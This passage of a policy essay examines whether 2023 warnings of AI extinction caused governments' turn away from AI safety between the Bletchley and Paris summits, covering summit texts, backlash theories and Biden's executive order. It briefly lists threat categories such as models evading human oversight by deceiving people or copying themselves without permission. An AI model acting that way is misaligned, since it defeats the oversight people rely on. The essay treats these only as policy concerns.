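# From Bletchley to Paris: did warnings of AI catastrophe cause the political turn against "AI safety"?

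## What changed between the Bletchley and Paris summits

In November 2023 the British government brought ministers, AI companies and researchers to Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI models might cause catastrophic harm. The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. The US vice president said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The closing statement contained nothing about catastrophe, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign it.

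AI safety, in the broad sense, is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, but in summit politics the phrase often meant concern about catastrophe in particular. Between 2023 and 2025, several governments turned away from that concern towards adoption, investment and lighter regulation. People disagree about why. One explanation blames people who warned of human extinction, saying that they overreached and set politicians against the whole subject. Testing that explanation requires establishing the order of events, because some decisions associated with Paris were made earlier than people might assume.

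### The warnings of spring 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of new technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research, among other measures. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs, and asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The letter gathered 31,810 signatures.

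The other letter, released on 30 May by another American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, was a single sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were themselves developing AI. Leaders from Meta did not sign.

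The signatories of the March letter wanted companies to stop work and proposed a programme of regulation to accompany the halt. Those who signed the May letter proposed no policy, only that priority be given to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In this debate, presenting AI policy chiefly as a way to prevent that outcome is called the existential-risk framing. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, more or less adopted the May letter's framing while ignoring the remedy proposed in March.

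Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement. The government linked the two in its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, which cited the experts' warning of the week before that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. But the statement can hardly have been the origin of the whole plan, because Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May, the G7 leaders had discussed AI at Hiroshima the same month, and Britain had set up a £100 million taskforce on safe AI.

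Sunak explained the thinking at the Royal Society on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He quoted the extinction sentence in full and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then told listeners not to lose sleep over it, added "I don't want to be alarmist", and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. He did not propose a law. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" but to learn how to test the models, and he announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would examine advanced AI systems. He also defended inviting China, saying that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

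### Three summits in fifteen months

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official name** | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| **Dates** | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 |
| **Host** | Britain | South Korea, with Britain as co-chair | France, with India as co-chair |
| **Agenda** | Risks from the most capable AI models | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Innovation and investment, culture, sustainability, wider access to AI |
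| **Signatories** | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| **The three powers in dispute** | United States, Britain and China all signed | United States and Britain signed, China did not | China signed, United States and Britain did not |
| **Main product** | A shared declaration on risk | Safety promises from 16 companies; a plan to define thresholds for severe risk | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; a platform for public-interest AI |

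The governments at Bletchley concentrated on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, along with narrow systems that have dangerous capabilities. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned that "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from these models. It attributed the danger to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that systems might not do what people want and that people might be unable to control them.

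The Bletchley Declaration's language was strong for a text that both the United States and China signed, but much milder than that of the letters of spring 2023. It does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". The UK government (2023) advertised the declaration as a world first. The signatories agreed to identify shared risks, gather evidence and build policies in proportion to the risk, while accepting that countries' approaches would differ and that regulation should be "pro-innovation". They did not promise a pause or a licensing regime. Several paragraphs covered health, education, bias, privacy, the digital divide and the United Nations' development goals, so the United States and Britain had already signed a text containing much of the vocabulary people now associate with Paris.

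On the second day a smaller group met without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that leaders of ten countries and the EU joined companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to discuss how governments and developers might work together on testing. A week later a minister told the UK Parliament that the practical results were the new institute and an international report on the state of the science, led by Bengio, one of the two leading names on the extinction statement. The United States announced its own safety institute that November.

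At Seoul, six months after Bletchley, governments broadened the agenda. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals and gave none of them priority. Yet ministers went into more detail on catastrophic risk than anyone had at Bletchley. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help a non-state group build chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also agreed to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, with proposals due for discussion before the summit in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

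According to ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies accepted the same deadline, promising to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by then. The Chinese firm Zhipu was one of them, although the Chinese government signed neither of the Seoul declarations.

The last paragraph of the leaders' text, from May 2024, refers to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". The French had therefore already dropped the word "safety" from the title when Joe Biden was president and Sunak was prime minister, and both governments signed a document that used the new name. Donald Trump's return to office did not cause the change.

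### The Paris agenda and the Paris text

The Paris summit drew more than a thousand people from over a hundred countries, compared with about a hundred people at Bletchley, according to Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. Caroli read the summit's new name as a shift from an exclusive focus on safety to a focus on adoption, with themes of innovation and investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, used the summit to announce investment in French AI.

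The Paris summit produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories set six priorities: wider access to AI, AI that is open and ethical as well as safe, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, environmental sustainability, and international cooperation. They added a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on jobs.

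The Paris statement gives safety one short paragraph. The signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised Bletchley and Seoul for their part in international cooperation, and took note of the voluntary commitments launched there. They promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the statement in any form, whereas it appears more than fifteen times in the Bletchley Declaration. The statement doesn't mention frontier AI, loss of control or the Seoul thresholds, and the idea that advanced AI might do catastrophic damage is gone. Caroli thought that the concept of safety had seemingly disappeared from the official documents, which is slightly too strong, since the statement still uses the adjective "safe" alongside "secure and trustworthy".

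The omission was already in a draft that the organisers had on 30 January, twelve days before Vance spoke. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, obtained the draft and printed it in *Leaked*. The final statement is nearly identical, including the paragraph on safety. The EU's member states had all voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The French hosts and the governments that negotiated with them were therefore responsible for the omission, and Vance's speech had no part in it. Transformer also noted that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

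Readers noticed what had been removed from the text and disagreed about whether the change was good. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI told Transformer that the draft was a "wasted opportunity", the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the final version, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. Academics writing in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* welcomed the move away from rhetoric about existential threats and towards human rights, inclusivity and the future of work.

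Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley in 2023, 22 are on the Canadian list of Paris signatories. The six missing are the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, treats the absences as refusals to sign by several countries from the Bletchley process. But Climate Action counted 61 signatory countries, while the Canadian list has 58, so a few of the absences may only reflect when each list was compiled.

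### Vance's speech and the two refusals

JD Vance, who had been vice president for three weeks, said near the start of his speech to the Paris summit on 11 February, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*). He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and he warned his hosts against excessive regulation.

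The same day, it became clear that neither the United States nor Britain would sign. The reasons on record do not support the idea of a joint rejection of AI safety, though headlines that paired the two countries have encouraged that idea.

The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a government spokesperson explaining that ministers agreed with much of the text but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough into the "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports Downing Street as adding that Britain had always wanted safety built into AI from the outset. A spokesman also denied that the decision had anything to do with the Americans. Taken at face value, these statements mean that Britain refused because the declaration contained too little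 about security. That is fairly close to what the safety campaigners were saying, although national security and the risk of losing control of AI only partly overlap.

There are reasons not to take Britain's explanation entirely at face value. An unnamed person close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", in a Financial Times report preserved in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, which is hard to reconcile with the official complaint that it was too vague. A British government source cited by PYMNTS said that Britain had been unable to get specific language changed, but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. Ministers' answers in Parliament did not identify the wording either. The science minister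 repeated the original explanation in a written answer on 26 February (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). When Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked him in April which words he had wanted to remove, he offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *AI*). In July another minister answered a similar question from Lord Effingham with the same two reasons in nearly the same words (Twycross, 2025).

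British officials used the same wording for five months, which is equally consistent with a sincere objection and with a line agreed to avoid a quarrel. The obvious alternative is that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington. The Oxford academics suspected this was at least part of the reason. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer beforehand that if the Americans stayed out, Britain should strongly consider doing so too. No document or named official confirms that this was the motive.

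The evidence for why the United States refused to sign is second-hand. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* carried reports of American concern about phrases such as "sustainable and inclusive AI", and RUSI described the objection to diversity and inclusivity language as widespread speculation. Caroli at CSIS also cited the passages on the environment. A source close to the organisers, cited in PYMNTS, had expected Washington to abstain because it resisted strict regulation. The German broadcaster DW, in Hallam (2025), *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, looked for the explanation in Vance's speech, in which he complained about regulation and ideological bias.

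These accounts differ in detail, and most rest on unnamed sources, but they agree on the general direction. Transformer had predicted trouble over the same vocabulary before the summit opened. None of the accounts mentions extinction, loss of control or frontier AI as the sticking point, which is unsurprising because the French had already left all three out of the text. The Trump administration turned down a text about inclusion, sustainability and international cooperation, themes that the Biden administration had accepted at Bletchley and Seoul.

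The British and American objections to the statement differed, as CSIS observed, and on global governance they were close to opposite. British ministers complained that the statement was too unclear about it, while the Americans reportedly disliked how much international governance the statement included. The word "sustainable" in the title was, on most accounts, part of the reason the United States didn't sign, but it can hardly have been Britain's reason, since Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit.

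### Three decisions, perhaps three causes

"Paris" therefore refers to three decisions by three governments. France decided to build the summit around action and to leave catastrophic risk out of the text. It had settled the summit's name by May 2024 and the text's wording by the end of January 2025. If the warnings of 2023 explain these choices, they must have influenced people in Paris well before Trump took office. Bouverot's remark about science fiction suggests that this is at least possible.

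The American decision is harder to connect to the warnings, because the document the administration refused to sign barely mentioned them. Vance's dismissal of "AI safety" is better evidence of hostility to the subject than the missing signature, but what caused that hostility is a separate question. Britain's Labour government, which had inherited Sunak's institute, also stayed out in 2025 and said it wanted more about security. Either that was its real reason, in which case the refusal was hardly a reaction against warnings of danger, or it was following the Americans, in which case the cause is whatever led the Americans to refuse. An explanation that fits one of these three governments may not explain much about the other two.

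## The backlash claim: the warnings of 2023 overreached

Proponents of the backlash claim blame the warners themselves, arguing that the existential-risk framing of 2023 was a substantial cause of the turn away from safety. Several of them take the risks seriously, and for them the claim is closer to self-criticism than to an attack.

A complete version of the argument has five steps:

1. The warnings of 2023 were extreme, or came before there was enough evidence for them.
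2. The people who gave them, or their allies, attached costly demands, such as a halt to development or a licence to build large models.
3. The warnings and demands created opponents, or gave existing opponents a reason to organise.
4. By 2025 those opponents had influence over policy.
5. Without the framing, governments would have turned away from safety less sharply.

The second step fits the March 2023 letter but not the extinction statement or the Bletchley summit, so anyone who feared licensing in 2023 was reacting to what advocates wanted or to laws under discussion elsewhere. The fifth step is the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the warnings. People also disagree about how the warnings did damage, and some of their accounts conflict.

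### Demands that produce opponents

Eight months before the Paris summit, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described one way that warnings can backfire, so he was not explaining the summit's outcome in hindsight. In *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2024) discussed GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 while he worked there. OpenAI warned that people might misuse the model, for example to generate misleading news and spam, and at first released only part of it. Many people took this for marketing or for an insult to academic openness. Others built and released comparable models. Clark suspects that fewer would have done so if OpenAI had published its own model, because they would have had less desire to "prove us wrong".

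The misuses did happen, but later than OpenAI expected and with much better models. In Clark's view, they also had less effect. The cost of training such a model fell from perhaps $50,000 to about $250 in five years, so restrictions could not have held it back for long. Clark concluded that people who correctly foresee a danger are still bad at judging when it will arrive and how severe it will be, and that this is a big problem when they use the forecast to justify current policy.

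By 2024 Clark thought that people in AI policy might be repeating the mistake on a larger scale. He disagreed with proposals to license developers, make it harder to release large open models, halt development worldwide and create new compliance bureaucracies. He argued that the more a proposal focuses on risk, the more power it tends to give a regulator, and that governments rarely give power back. Someone who believes that humanity's survival is at stake may not notice how unreasonable such ideas sound to everyone else. Clark warned that advocates who want an army to save the future also "create and equip an army from the present" to fight against them.

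The GPT-2 story is only suggestive. Researchers copy interesting models for many reasons, and building a rival model is very different from lobbying a government. Clark also had a stake in the debate, because Anthropic would have needed a licence under the schemes he criticised. He still wanted governments to monitor AI and measure its capabilities, and he accepted that significant regulation might become necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected.

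A year later, Clark (2025) described a different difficulty in *Import AI 410*. He imagined a senior official who spends the morning on a war in Europe, inflation and terrorist plots, then meets an earnest young person with a PhD who explains that something like a god will arrive in two years and may kill everyone. He wrote that people who talk like this "often don't recognize how completely crazy they sound". Every remedy would use up the official's staff, money or political favours, and success would be invisible because it would be a catastrophe that did not happen.

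Clark said he meant this as an illustration of how hard the work is, not as a criticism. But it suggests that safety could also lose its place on the agenda through neglect, without any backlash. An overworked official who finds a warning outlandish will probably put it aside, even if nobody organises against it.

### A small window and a party label

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, put more weight on timing. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 opened a policy window, a short period in which politicians are ready to act on a new issue. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, published two months before the Paris summit, Leicht (2024) judged this window "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Safety advocates wanted binding rules for capabilities that did not yet exist, and they needed vivid dangers to justify those rules. They usually hedged in their own documents,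 but politicians remembered the dire scenarios and forgot the hedges. Such rules also bring paperwork and delay immediately, while their benefits come later.

Leicht's example of crying wolf is the fear that AI would help people make dangerous pathogens. He wrote that advocates left some decision-makers with a more urgent sense of this risk than the facts justified, and lost credibility when evidence appeared that current models posed only limited biological risks. But in 2025 Clark reported on a test of practical virology knowledge in which OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped make the test. Answering questions is not the same as helping a novice make a virus, but the result suggests the advocates were early rather than wrong. Being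 early may still have done them as much political damage as being wrong.

Leicht wrote that in California, SB 1047, a safety bill that failed in 2024, had left "a galvanized opposition" whose members now knew one another and knew which arguments worked. He also thought President Biden's executive order on AI was in peril. Britain was an exception, because the new Labour government had mostly kept its predecessor's commitments. In Europe, he argued, the European Union's AI Act had used up political goodwill and left a French government that seemed intent on obstructing safety efforts. This is the closest any version of the backlash claim comes to linking safety advocacy to the hosts in Paris. But in Leicht's account the French were reacting to a law they disliked, and the letters of 2023 played at most an indirect part.

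After the summit, Leicht emphasized partisanship. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he wrote that safety had come to be seen as a Biden-era form of technology regulation. It was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", yet Democrats did not care about it enough to defend it. He argued that advocates had made this worse by their choice of allies. In Europe they had joined a broad coalition of civil society groups to save the AI Act, and in California they had accepted support from the actors' union, which opponents could accuse of simply wanting less AI. He thought a clever new framing was unlikely to help with politicians who already associated safety with the other side.

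Leicht also conceded that outside causes were "a genuine part of the answer". The public mood had swung against Democrats and against technology regulation, and safety was associated with both. This is a large concession, because if that association did the damage, what advocates had said about extinction may have mattered little, and a Republican administration might have scrapped a much milder programme because it came from Biden. All that remains of the backlash claim is that advocates could have avoided the association. Leicht thought they might have done so by concentrating on the safety institutes, which drew much less opposition than regulation did and could have built credibility for later.

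### The associations of a word

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thought the problem was the phrase "AI safety" itself. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he wrote that the two letters of 2023 left politicians embarrassed to endorse what sounded like science fiction but afraid to dismiss it completely. So they adopted a term flexible enough to cover cyberattacks and disinformation while also placating people who feared extinction. In his view, the term never lost its association with runaway machines. He thought it hurt even the safety institutes, because their name suggested a preoccupation with extinction when their staff were in fact testing models for more immediate dangers.

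Unlike Clark and Leicht, MacCarthy was glad of the result and saw the turn as largely a correction. He wanted governments to go on testing models for help with biological weapons and hacking, and thought they could do it better without the distraction. He even regretted that the United States and Britain had not signed the Paris statement, since their signatures would have confirmed that existential risk was off the agenda.

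MacCarthy's best evidence is that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon after the Paris summit. The government evidently found the old name inconvenient, but it is less clear that it wanted to distance itself from warnings of extinction in particular, because some people suspected it was abandoning work on algorithmic bias. MacCarthy also overstated how much safety had dominated the earlier summits. He wrote that the governments at Seoul concentrated on safety to the exclusion of almost everything else, but the leaders there had set innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as goals.

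Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who studies industrial economics, gives a nearly opposite history of the phrase. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he recalls that people worried about human extinction used "AI safety" first, that others worried about misinformation and bias then took it over, and that the original users retreated to "AI alignment". If he is right, a politician who sneered at AI safety in 2025 may have been thinking of censorship by chatbots rather than extinction, and we can't tell which from the phrase alone.

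### Alarm as advertising

Landau-Taylor's main argument, published on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit opened, was that the warnings had persuaded people too well. He pointed out that Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, had met its founder at an event held by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the person best known for warning of AI catastrophe. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and co-founded OpenAI with others months later. The people who most feared powerful AI had thus helped start the companies building it. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leading figures in the movement whether their campaign might inspire people to speed up the research, and that both thought it entirely plausible.

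He expected governments to behave as the entrepreneurs had. If advocates convinced Washington that AI was the key to the future, officials would fund it and direct it to military purposes, as they had done with other powerful technologies, rather than regulate it to a halt. Critics were already charging that the people who raised the alarm had done their best to accelerate AI, for instance in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024).

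Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized claims about language models, took up the argument in 2026 after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. He wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that Anthropic had resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and for drones that act without human supervision, and that Pete Hegseth, who ran the Pentagon, responded by turning to OpenAI. Marcus drew on an essay by Casey Mock, which BB (2026) quotes at length in *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda*. Mock compared Hegseth to a child who has seen McDonald's advertisements all his life and is now driving past a McDonald's. He argued that nobody should have been surprised that politicians wanted AI, because people had told them for years that it was the hinge of history and that whoever controlled it would control the future.

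Marcus added that the warnings had given AI companies free publicity and encouraged the White House to think that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He and Mock both believed that the forecasts behind the alarm were badly wrong. That belief has become less convincing as the models have improved, but their political argument doesn't depend on it, because an accurate warning about a powerful technology can also make governments want it.

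This account differs from MacCarthy's, in which officials found the warnings ridiculous. In Marcus's, they believed what the warnings said about AI's power but ignored what they said about its danger. A politician could hold both attitudes, but then it is hard to say whether gentler warnings would have made him more cautious or only less interested. Marcus and Mock were also writing about a dispute over military contracts a year after Paris. They offer no evidence that Vance or Macron got their ambitions for AI from people who feared it. Both men could instead have got them from AI companies, which were making equally grand promises.

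### What would count as backlash

Journalists use "backlash" for almost any opposition, and political scientists disagree about how much narrower the term should be. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, defines it fairly broadly. In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (2022), he says a policy backlash occurs when a change in policy, or an attempt at one, produces widely noticed resistance. By this definition, a campaign for licensing could provoke a backlash even if no government adopted licensing. Patashnik also uses the term "counter-mobilisation" for opponents organising in response to a policy or campaign they see as a threat. His earlier article *Limiting Policy Backlash* adds that these opponents reduce the power of the policy's supporters and make the policy harder to entrench or extend.

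Threats do not automatically provoke a backlash. According to SoRelle's (2025) review of *Countermobilization*, Patashnik thinks opponents need a motive, the means to sustain a campaign, and an opportunity, such as officials they can persuade. The motive usually comes from the policy. According to the publisher's summary of the book (Patashnik, 2023), policies provoke people by imposing losses or overreaching, among other things. The people who issued the warnings of 2023 are accused of overreach, so the backlash claim is at least consistent with his theory.

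His data are a reason for caution about it, though. Patashnik coded 1,932 New York Times articles from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned a backlash over a domestic issue. The number of articles peaked in 1964, but 2016, 2017 and 2019 were also among the top five years, and by then the subject had spread from civil rights to health care, trade and immigration. Where the resistance had a clear political direction, it was mostly conservative. He attributes the spread partly to polarisation, which gives each party a reason to oppose whatever the other starts. Republicans might well therefore have resisted a Democratic administration's AI policy even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

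SoRelle objects that Patashnik's definition is broad enough to include ordinary politics, in which people who stand to lose money lobby against the loss. *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) defines backlash much more narrowly, as a large, negative and lasting shift in public opinion in response to an event that threatens the status quo. Its test case was the 2010 election in which Iowans removed three judges after a ruling that legalised gay marriage. News organisations treated the result as a classic backlash. From campaign contributions and voting records, Bishin and colleagues concluded that it looked more like a campaign led by organisations that had opposed gay rights all along. The same thing could have happened with AI. A company or investor who already disliked regulation could have seized on the talk of extinction as an easy target, and observers would then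 mistake that existing opposition for a reaction to the warnings.

Zürn and Alter (2020), in *Theorizing Backlash Politics*, define backlash politics as having a retrograde objective, using extraordinary goals or tactics, and having entered mainstream public discourse. By this definition, a government that set out to undo an existing safety regime might qualify, but one that merely prefers investment to safety would not. Critics writing in *Backlash* find even this concept hard to distinguish from ordinary disputes over norms. Climate policy is perhaps the nearest comparison, because its advocates also ask for expensive action against a future danger. Patterson, Anisimova and colleagues (2025), in *Reactions to policy action*, treat backlash to climate policy as an abrupt negative reaction to something policymakers have done. The review *Climate policy backlash* lists the defence of material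 interests and "ordinary" politics among the rival explanations for it.

None of these scholars was writing about AI, and none proposes quite the following test. It combines Patashnik's interest in motives and means with Bishin and colleagues' suspicion that an apparent reaction may have begun before its supposed cause.

| What to establish | What would support it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
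| **Timing** | Opposition grew after the warnings and before the decision in question | Opposition that already existed, or a decision that came first |
| **A route** | Identifiable people took up the objection and had influence over the government that decided | Critics and officials who happened to use similar words |
| **A reaction to the framing itself** | Decision-makers objected to talk of extinction or loss of control, or to demands that rested on it | A general dislike of regulation, of Democrats or of international agreements |
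| **A counterfactual** | Governments were kinder to comparable policies that nobody had presented as a defence against extinction | The fact that the turn came after the warnings |

Clark and Leicht both predicted trouble before it arrived. Their correct forecasts do not confirm their explanation, however, because a change of government would have produced much the same outcome. The dates also rule out some causes. The French had taken "safety" out of the summit's title by May 2024, before Clark's essay and before SB 1047 failed. The quarrel in California is therefore a poor explanation for the title, though it may have influenced Washington in 2025. The letters of 2023 and the negotiations over the European AI Act came early enough to have influenced the title.

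### How radicals affect moderates

Part of the backlash claim is that people who wanted a modest programme of model testing suffered for the statements of people who wanted everything to stop. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. Radicals can damage the reputation and effectiveness of moderates in the same movement, improve them, or do some of both, according to Haines in *Radical Flank Effects*. Whether someone counts as a radical depends on how legitimate outsiders find that person's aims, language and tactics.

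Grandy and Hiatt describe two radical flank effects. In a positive effect, outsiders contrast moderates with radicals, and the moderates seem reasonable. In a negative effect, outsiders lump the two groups together, and moderate proposals lose support because of the extreme ones. Politicians can deliberately encourage this lumping. Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest* describes the extremes as becoming "an easy strawman" for officials who want to resist change.

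Critics of the AI warnings could build such a strawman almost at once. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complained that within days of the March 2023 letter, the discussion had moved from a six-month pause to Yudkowsky's TIME article about being willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A legislator who heard a proposal for safety testing in 2024 and thought of airstrikes would be an example of the negative effect.

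In 2023 itself, the positive effect seems at least as likely. Sunak ignored the call for a moratorium and offered a testing institute, which must have looked moderate by comparison. Both effects may have occurred, because the audience changed. A British prime minister in 2023 saw Hinton and Bengio as eminent scientists with a worrying message, while a Republican official two years later may have seen them as part of a campaign for regulation. It is also hard to say who the radicals were, because the heads of the leading AI companies also signed the extinction statement.

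### What the warners' defenders reply

The warnings may have done harm later, but they first helped create what governments then turned away from. Leicht, who does not defend the strategy, credits repeated meetings between Sunak and prominent safety advocates with both the Bletchley summit and Britain's safety institute. A summit might have happened anyway, but probably not one with catastrophe at the top of its agenda.

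This complicates the fifth step of the backlash claim. The turn would trivially have been smaller without the warnings, because governments would have had less safety policy to abandon. The claim is interesting only if it means that governments would have been doing more about catastrophic risk in 2025 had advocates spoken more mildly in 2023. By that measure, Leicht's preferred strategy of building institutes first looks attractive. But Sunak may have founded his institute partly because the vivid scenarios had alarmed him. If so, advocates could not have won the institute so easily without the language that Leicht thinks damaged their credibility.

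Some of what the summits produced also lasted. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the companies' safety frameworks would probably be the summits' legacy. All the major Western laboratories had issued one by the Paris summit, although he thought Meta's showed disdain for the exercise and xAI's was still a draft. He did not expect voluntary promises to be enough.

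Other defenders doubt that moderation was ever a safe choice. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised the head of Anthropic in 2026 for asking for transparency first and binding rules later while predicting powerful AI within a year or two. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light transparency law. If the danger is that close, a patient strategy is also risky. Leicht conceded a version of this point, that advocates who believed 2023 was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder. His advice makes most sense if risks grow gradually and with some warning.

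The defenders blame the people who ran the Paris summit for how it turned out. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, argued in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that "national self-interest" had derailed it. Macron had turned the summit into a showcase for French technology, above all for the AI company Mistral, which a former French minister had co-founded. The organisers relegated the international scientific report on AI safety, commissioned at Bletchley, to a side event. Zvi agreed that the hosts were after money, and blamed Vance's speech on arguments that American investors had supplied.

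Hashim and Zvi both sympathise with the warnings, so they had reason to blame something else, but the motives they point to would have existed without any talk of extinction. A president who wants investment has no reason to host a summit about catastrophe, however mildly scientists describe the danger. A backlash could still have played a part. The French may have wanted a different summit because of their own interests, and found it easy to drop the warnings because of the warnings' reputation. The chief organiser's remark about science fiction would fit that explanation.

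Zvi also wrote that the American delegation had demanded that catastrophic risks be removed from the Paris statement. If so, the United States shares responsibility for an omission that otherwise looks like France's decision. But the risks were already missing from the draft of 30 January, only ten days after Trump's inauguration, so the new administration would have had to act fast.

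## The partisan explanation: governments changed

The simplest explanation for the American part of the turn is that Republicans won the 2024 election. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Vance gave his speech in Paris three weeks later.

The timing favours this explanation. Biden's government signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and the Seoul declaration in May 2024, a year after the extinction statement. If the warnings were enough to turn a government against AI safety, they should have had some effect on Biden's, which had heard them throughout. Instead, American policy changed when a new administration took office. Amit Elazari, who runs a policy analysis company and attended the Paris summit, gave a more mundane explanation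 in CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025). She found the American refusal to sign unsurprising because the new administration was still working out its own policy.

### What Biden's order required

The part of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) closest to that year's warnings concerned "dual-use foundation models". Biden defined these as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. His examples were models that help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

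Any company developing or planning to develop such a model had to tell the government. Until officials settled on a better test, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

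Companies had to describe how they protected a model from theft and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. At first this meant any tests they had run on whether the model could help people obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model, so it fell well short of the moratorium the March letter's signatories wanted and the licensing Clark opposed.

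Much of the order had nothing to do with catastrophe, and a Republican could dislike those parts without having any opinion on whether AI might end the world. In the opening paragraph, Biden listed fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security, but not extinction. One of his eight principles was that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights, and he gave that subject its own section. He told the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing, the labor secretary to publish guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors, and the housing department to address tenant-screening software. He also wanted workers to have a say over AI, including through collective bargaining.

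### What Republicans objected to

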